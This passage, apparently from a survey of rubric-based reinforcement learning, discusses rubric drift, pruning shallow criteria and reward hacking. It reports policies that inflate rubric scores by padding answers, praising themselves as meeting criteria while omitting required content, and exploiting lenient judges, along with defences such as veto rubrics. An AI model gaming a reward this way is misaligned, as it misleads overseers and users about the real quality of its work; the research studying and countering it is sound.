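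The rubrics also moved closer to expert judgement in medicine. Using them, Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the rankings from HealthBench's physician-written rubrics on 58.4% of answer pairs, compared with 53.0% using the untrained generator's rubrics. Severe drift should have lowered this agreement. But 58.4% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the criteria could have improved overall while drifting on particular qualities.

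Training generators with different judges would test this more directly. If drift occurs because the judge reads poorly, a generator trained with a stronger judge should write more criteria about qualities such as empathy and coherence. *EvoLM* trained generators with judges of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but it compared their accuracy and the resulting policies, not the content of their criteria. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge led to the best policy. One explanation *EvoLM* offers is that larger judges tolerate vague criteria, so the generator is under less pressure to write precise ones.

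### Testing a criterion with good and poor answers

Asking whether a poor answer can pass a concrete criterion, and whether a good answer can fail it, helps to distinguish a useful criterion from an easy substitute.

| Criterion | Can a poor answer pass? | Can a good answer fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the largest area as 144 | Only by luck or with bad reasoning | No |
| Uses a single paragraph without markdown | Yes, with the wrong treatment | Yes, with a clear list |
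| Uses "innovation" twice per paragraph, as the user asked | Yes, with empty text | No |
| Offers coping strategies to someone who wants to understand dread | Yes, with a generic list | Yes, with a good explanation |
| Does not recommend a dangerous insulin dose | Yes, by saying very little | No |

Failing good answers is usually a more serious fault in a criterion than passing poor ones, because it penalises quality directly. Almost every criterion passes some poor answers, since one criterion can't test everything, and this becomes a problem when the criterion has too much weight. The requirement to use the word "innovation" is legitimate because it comes from the user, but meeting it shouldn't make up for empty content.

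Rubricon includes similar questions in its instructions for writing some of its criteria. If an answer could meet a proposed criterion while being wrong about the central question, the model must drop the criterion or give it the lowest weight, 1 (a critical criterion gets 5). It must also drop or downgrade a criterion that a correct answer could fail by using a different valid approach. These checks still depend on the model's ability to identify such answers.

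### Removing shallow criteria

Rubricon, which the company Handshake AI published in October 2026, also tests criteria on actual answers. For each prompt, the system first collects five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-5.1 then writes five rubrics from the prompt, its own answers and any reference material, and GPT-5 mini grades all eight answers three times on each criterion. The difference between the two models' pass rates is the criterion's edge:

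$$e(c) = \bar{v}_{\text{strong}}(c) - \bar{v}_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

The system keeps the rubric with the highest average edge, then runs two rounds of adding missing criteria and pruning. Pruning removes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10 or if a model judges that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it. Tkachenko and colleagues call the second kind shallow.

Choosing a rubric by its average edge risks drift toward what is easy to score, because the edge is a measured gap. In practice, this choice raised the average correlation with expert rubrics only from 0.359 to 0.364. The pruning threshold carries less risk because it only removes criteria that weak answers meet clearly more often than strong ones. It doesn't rank the rest, so criteria with measured gaps of 0.18 and 0.27 would both be kept.

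To evaluate the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues used the generated and expert ones to rank answers from eight other models. The table gives the rank correlation before and after each round of pruning.

| Benchmark | First round: before | First round: after | Second round: before | Second round: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (finance, consulting and physics) | 0.358 | 0.405 | 0.374 | 0.424 |
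| ACE (consumer questions) | 0.376 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.385 |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.372 | 0.388 |

Pruning raised the correlation in seven of eight cases. The largest gains were on ProfBench, which had only 28 tasks, while the gains on the two biggest benchmarks were between 0.011 and 0.016. The table combines both reasons for removing a criterion, so it doesn't show how much removing shallow criteria contributed.

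A step that looks for missing criteria helped more than the first round of pruning. It raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, while the first pruning raised it from 0.395 to 0.408. In this step, a model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets the whole rubric. A second prompt, which omits the rubric, asks for the answer's defects, and a third asks for new criteria based on them. Drift would suggest a falling share of criteria about reasoning, but during the first round that share grew by 33% to 45% in relative terms on every benchmark, according to categories assigned by a model.

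In one HealthBench prompt, a user's friend has eaten peanuts, his throat is swelling and he is struggling to breathe. The first rubric's ranking of eight answers correlated at 0.613 with the physicians' ranking. After the system added four criteria, the correlation fell to 0.420. One of the new criteria penalised absolute certainty about the diagnosis. Cautious wording is easy to detect, but it was a poor guide to quality here. An answer that plainly diagnosed anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, failed the criterion, while one that said it "could be anaphylaxis" passed, although the physicians' rubric favoured the first. Pruning removed that criterion and six others, and the correlation rose to 0.925.

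The other six criteria were all prohibitions that the system labelled shallow. One penalised advice that could increase the danger, such as telling the friend to walk or exercise. An empty answer violates no prohibition, so a test based on weak answers will tend to remove them. But without that criterion, an answer that correctly told the user to call an ambulance and then recommended a walk would lose no points for the walk. Safety prohibitions need a different test, one that checks whether a dangerous answer would fail.

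Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench prompts using the finished rubrics. On 500 new prompts, it scored 0.739 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 0.708 after training on rubrics from the strongest competing method. The lead was similar with two other judges. These results support the system as a whole but don't isolate the effect of pruning.

### Rubrics with deliberate faults

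Damaging a rubric on purpose lets researchers check whether a diagnostic method finds a known fault. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics for tasks that AI agents perform. They deleted, duplicated, merged or rewrote between a quarter and three quarters of the criteria. Their list of faults includes "hackable" and "rigid" criteria, which broadly correspond to criteria that poor answers can pass and criteria that good answers can fail, respectively.

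They compared each damaged rubric with the original on 17 measures. One, the content validity ratio, dates from 1975 and asks a panel of experts whether a criterion is essential:

$$\mathrm{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of the $N$ experts who call criterion $i$ essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, −1 if none does, and 0.6 if four out of five do. Aich and colleagues simulated the panel by having GPT-5.5 play five specialists suited to the task.

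Making criteria hackable lowered the average ratio more than any other fault did, with an effect size of −2.83 (0.8 usually counts as large). The ratio fell further as the share of damaged criteria grew, so it also indicated how bad the damage was. Because the panel votes on how important a criterion is, not on whether a judge can apply it, the ratio could help to distinguish drift from useful concreteness. In a run like *EvoLM*'s, it would be an improvement if criteria became easier to check but stayed essential, while a falling ratio would suggest drift.

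A simple classifier using all 17 measures had 75.0% accuracy in identifying which of eight faults a rubric contained. Claude Opus 4.8, working from the rubric's text, had 56.7% accuracy. The classifier had an easier task because it was given the differences from the undamaged rubric, while Claude saw only one version and also had to recognise undamaged rubrics, which it did only 18% of the time. A developer who suspects drift in a new rubric may have no clean original, but saved versions from earlier in training could serve as a substitute.

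Some measures can also give higher scores to flawed criteria, such as those that bundle several requirements together. When Aich and colleagues merged separate criteria into one, their average relevance rose, with an effect size of 1.50. *EvoLM*'s later criteria often combine several requirements, such as the number of paragraphs, their titles and the marks between them. A developer who tracked only relevance might mistake this bundling for better content.

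Expert rubrics aren't a perfect standard either. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the experts tended to give more weight to criteria that the simulated panel considered less essential. The experts or the panel could be mistaken, and human specialists would have to review the disagreements to find out. The deliberate faults were probably also more obvious than natural drift, in which each revision may look reasonable and the loss becomes clear only over many rounds.

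## Whether a growing rubric prevents reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its rubric score without improving at what the rubric was meant to measure. The rubric may omit something that matters, so that a poor answer can meet every criterion, or the judge may pass an answer that doesn't meet a criterion. An answer to the insulin prompt that buries good advice under pages of repetition loses no marks for it, because no criterion penalises repetition. An answer that says only that many people dislike needles gets undeserved credit if the judge accepts this as addressing the patient's fear. Adding a criterion can repair an omission, but an overly generous judge may misgrade the new criterion as well.

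### Separating the two sources

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two sources separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Since only the judge differed, any gap between the two scores came from the judging. The panel's models also compared answers from the trained and original policies without seeing the rubric. If they prefer the trained policy when they use the rubric but the original policy when they don't, the rubric probably leaves something out.

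For judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate every 25 steps:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in P_t \cap R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in P_t} w_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. $P_t$ is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training judge passes now but failed at the previous check, and $R_t$ is the set that all three panel models reject. The rate is therefore the share of newly earned credit that the panel unanimously rejects.

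With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rate can rise without more exploitation, because it also rises when genuine improvements become rarer. But the HealthBench score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of its gain (the paper reports 25%, which doesn't match its table). The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

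Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may have been deserved, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with experts about as well as the panel's members did on a separate set of expert-graded answers.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 undeserved credits. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

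Developers may be able to notice the problem without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\big]$$

For each answer $o$, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average log-probability per token given only the prompt, and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the same average given both the prompt and the rubric. The gap between them moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it writes with it. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point.

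### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The second source remained even with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original policy with the final one from the medical run judged by GPT-OSS-120B. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel had a clear preference both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the final policy on 373 of these (86%) when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 355 (82%) when it didn't. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why.

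| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the policy met more of the inclusion criteria and slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria, while its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more inclusion criteria also made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the policy seems to have added errors mainly by saying more.

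The size of the decline depends partly on how the panel was instructed. Only models compared the answers, and the prompt for comparisons without a rubric told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with mistakes. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained policy lost only 0.24 points overall, compared with 1.02 here. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still reduced the overall decline in GPT-5.4's ratings from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

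A sample of 500 of these rubrics had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 each, more than twice as many as HealthBench's. RubricHub had already added stricter criteria by comparing strong answers. A long rubric evidently doesn't prevent hacking if nearly all its criteria reward saying more. However, Mahmoud and colleagues didn't add criteria during training, so their results can't show whether criteria aimed at the policy's latest faults would have helped.

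### Answers that praise themselves

Self-praise is a simple way to exploit a judge. An answer to the insulin prompt might end by claiming that it has fully addressed the patient's fears, even though it never mentioned needles. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric while omitting the explanation or derivation the user had requested. To measure the effect, the paper flags such claims by their wording and has a judge grade the answers again, this time quoting supporting text for each criterion.

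After 600 steps of that run, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of groups. Some of those answers may have deserved it. But if answers get credit for only stating that they meet a criterion, a system that retires saturated criteria might remove that criterion just when the policy has learned to evade it.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe a remedy for such tricks. Their policy learned to exploit particular criteria early in training. They examined rollouts with suspiciously high scores, sorted the exploits into recurring patterns and wrote a separate defence rubric against them. Their system can apply such a rubric as a veto, so an answer that fails it loses the credit it earned elsewhere.

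Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training. They introduced it in later stages that also had different tasks, so the improvement may have had other causes. They had a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics but found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. Their finished model did better than its starting model on several open-ended tests, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that it did worse than the starting model on two instruction-following tests.

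### Turning exploits into criteria

The argument for a growing rubric is that this remedy can be applied to exploits in general. When an exploit appears in rollouts, comparing answers exposes it, and a new criterion then penalises it. DR Tulu's negative criteria against copied text and irrelevant code work this way.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, put the argument to a fairly direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 9,000 prompts, for each of which GPT-4.1 had written a model answer. During training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares the highest-scoring rollout with the model answer. If it decides that the rollout exploits a criterion, it rewrites that criterion or adds one that prohibits the exploit. Otherwise it looks for the most important difference in quality and turns it into a sharper criterion. An answer that violates a prohibition gets no reward at all:

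$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{k \in \text{prohibitions}} s_k$$

Here $r$ is the share of criteria the answer meets, and $s_k$ is 1 if it respects prohibition $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. In one case a user wanted a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the policy returned Python code. The model answer made the mistake obvious, and the system added a criterion requiring a broadcast script.

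The table shows results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on three tests with different scales. Higher is better on all of them.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Fixed rubrics and two general criteria against hacking | 2.4 | 82.0 | 2.94 |
| OnlineRubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 | 2.78 |
| Repairs only, without model answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
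| Repairs only, without the veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Repairs only | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Repairs and sharper quality criteria (full CARE) | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

Adding criteria with OnlineRubrics worked better than fixed rubrics on two tests but worse on InfoBench. The full system did best on all three. Two general criteria, written once, did about as well as continual repairs on InfoBench and FollowBench, but not on Arena-Hard.

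Li and colleagues also tracked how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4.1's over 300 steps, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding only sharper quality criteria delayed the decline until about step 200. Only the full system kept improving, reaching 47%. This test may favour CARE somewhat, because CARE's criteria came from comparisons with other answers by GPT-4.1.

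### Where the argument can fail

Comparing rollouts reveals an exploit only if some of them don't use it. If all eight answers contain self-praise, the generator has no contrast to work with. An answer from an earlier policy or another model can provide that contrast.

The generator also has to identify exploits correctly. In CARE, people agreed with 99.1% of the model's decisions about exploits when it had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. Without a reference answer, the repairs lowered the InfoBench score below that of fixed rubrics. The same Qwen model grades the answers and looks for exploits, so if it accepts implied content as explicit in grading, it may overlook the same fault in its search for exploits. Using another model might not help much, since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions.

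A controlled experiment could measure this shared blind spot. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment where they give the judge known biases and observe when the policy begins to exploit them. Researchers could give a bias first to the judge alone, then to both the judge and the rubric generator, and check each time whether the new criteria stop the exploit.

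Even a well-chosen criterion gives the judge one more chance to make a mistake. On the medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of the criteria it graded, by the panel's standard. At that rate, it would wrongly pass about one criterion in a rubric of 10 and nearly two in a rubric of 18. Long lists may also make judges less thorough. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on role-playing dialogues with up to 20 distinct faults. The judges found no more than about 15 when they graded every dimension at once. Grading each dimension separately removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

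But the same study gives a reason to keep filling gaps, because judges with a rubric tended to overlook faults it didn't list. In creative writing, edits that exploited such gaps raised the score noticeably in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% without these edits.

### How additions dilute correctness

Suppose a rubric has 20 points, 10 of them for correctness, and a system adds eight criteria worth 3 points each. Correctness falls from 50% of the score to 10/44, or about 23%, even though it is still worth 10 points.

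| Answer | Original rubric | After eight additions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, meets all the original criteria but none of the additions | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/44 = 0.45 |
| Wrong, but meets everything else | 10/20 = 0.50 | 34/44 = 0.77 |

The wrong answer now wins easily. Four of the additions would have been enough, because they are worth 12 points and correctness only 10.

In GRPO, the effect depends on how the additions vary across answers. If every answer meets them, they cancel out and correctness counts as much as before. Suppose instead that half the answers meet each addition, half are correct, and all tie on the other original criteria. A criterion worth $w$ points then contributes $w^2/4$ to the variance of the scores, so correctness, worth 10 points, contributes 25. If the eight additions are worth 3 points each and are unrelated, they contribute $8 \times 3^2/4 = 18$, and correctness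 accounts for 58% of the variance. But if the same answers meet all eight, the additions act like a single criterion worth 24 points and contribute $24^2/4 = 144$, which reduces the share due to correctness to 15%.

The second case is a real danger because one behavior can satisfy many criteria at once. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of the criteria that reward content. Adding eight criteria that each require another fact may therefore work much like adding one large reward for length. This becomes more likely if generated criteria also drift toward what is easy to score.

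### Limits, requirements and fixed criteria

A cap on the combined weight of additions would prevent the reversal. If the eight additions shared 5 points, correctness would keep 40% of the score and the additions could never outweigh it. But each addition would be worth only 0.625 points, too little to deter a policy from an exploit that earns more elsewhere. This kind of cap appears untested. The closest evidence is RARE's success with a rubric whose total stays constant, but RARE also differed in other ways from the growing rubric it beat.

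Required criteria avoid dilution altogether, because violating one removes the whole reward however long the rubric becomes. Without this veto, a prohibition counts as one criterion among many, and a policy can make up for violating it by meeting others. In CARE's experiments, removing the veto lowered all three scores, for example from 5.3 to 3.4 on Arena-Hard. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also handles serious violations, such as endless repetition or the wrong language, separately from ordinary criteria.

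However, a veto makes judge errors more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each of eight required criteria, and its errors are independent, 34% of good answers get no reward. Vetoes therefore suit a few clear requirements better than a growing list. CARE's vetoes target exploits, so they don't show how well a required criterion for factual correctness would work. Factual correctness would be much harder to judge.

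A fixed base rubric, as in OnlineRubrics and EvoRubric, keeps the original criteria from disappearing, but their share of the score can still shrink. In the example, the original 20 points would still fall to 45% of the total. The published results for these systems don't separately measure how much the base rubric reduces hacking.

Other proposals address reward hacking without growing the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to one list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a precision objective, and its evaluation checks whether every part of an answer was needed. This check addresses padding, which RubricHub's rubrics failed to prevent with 26 criteria per prompt.
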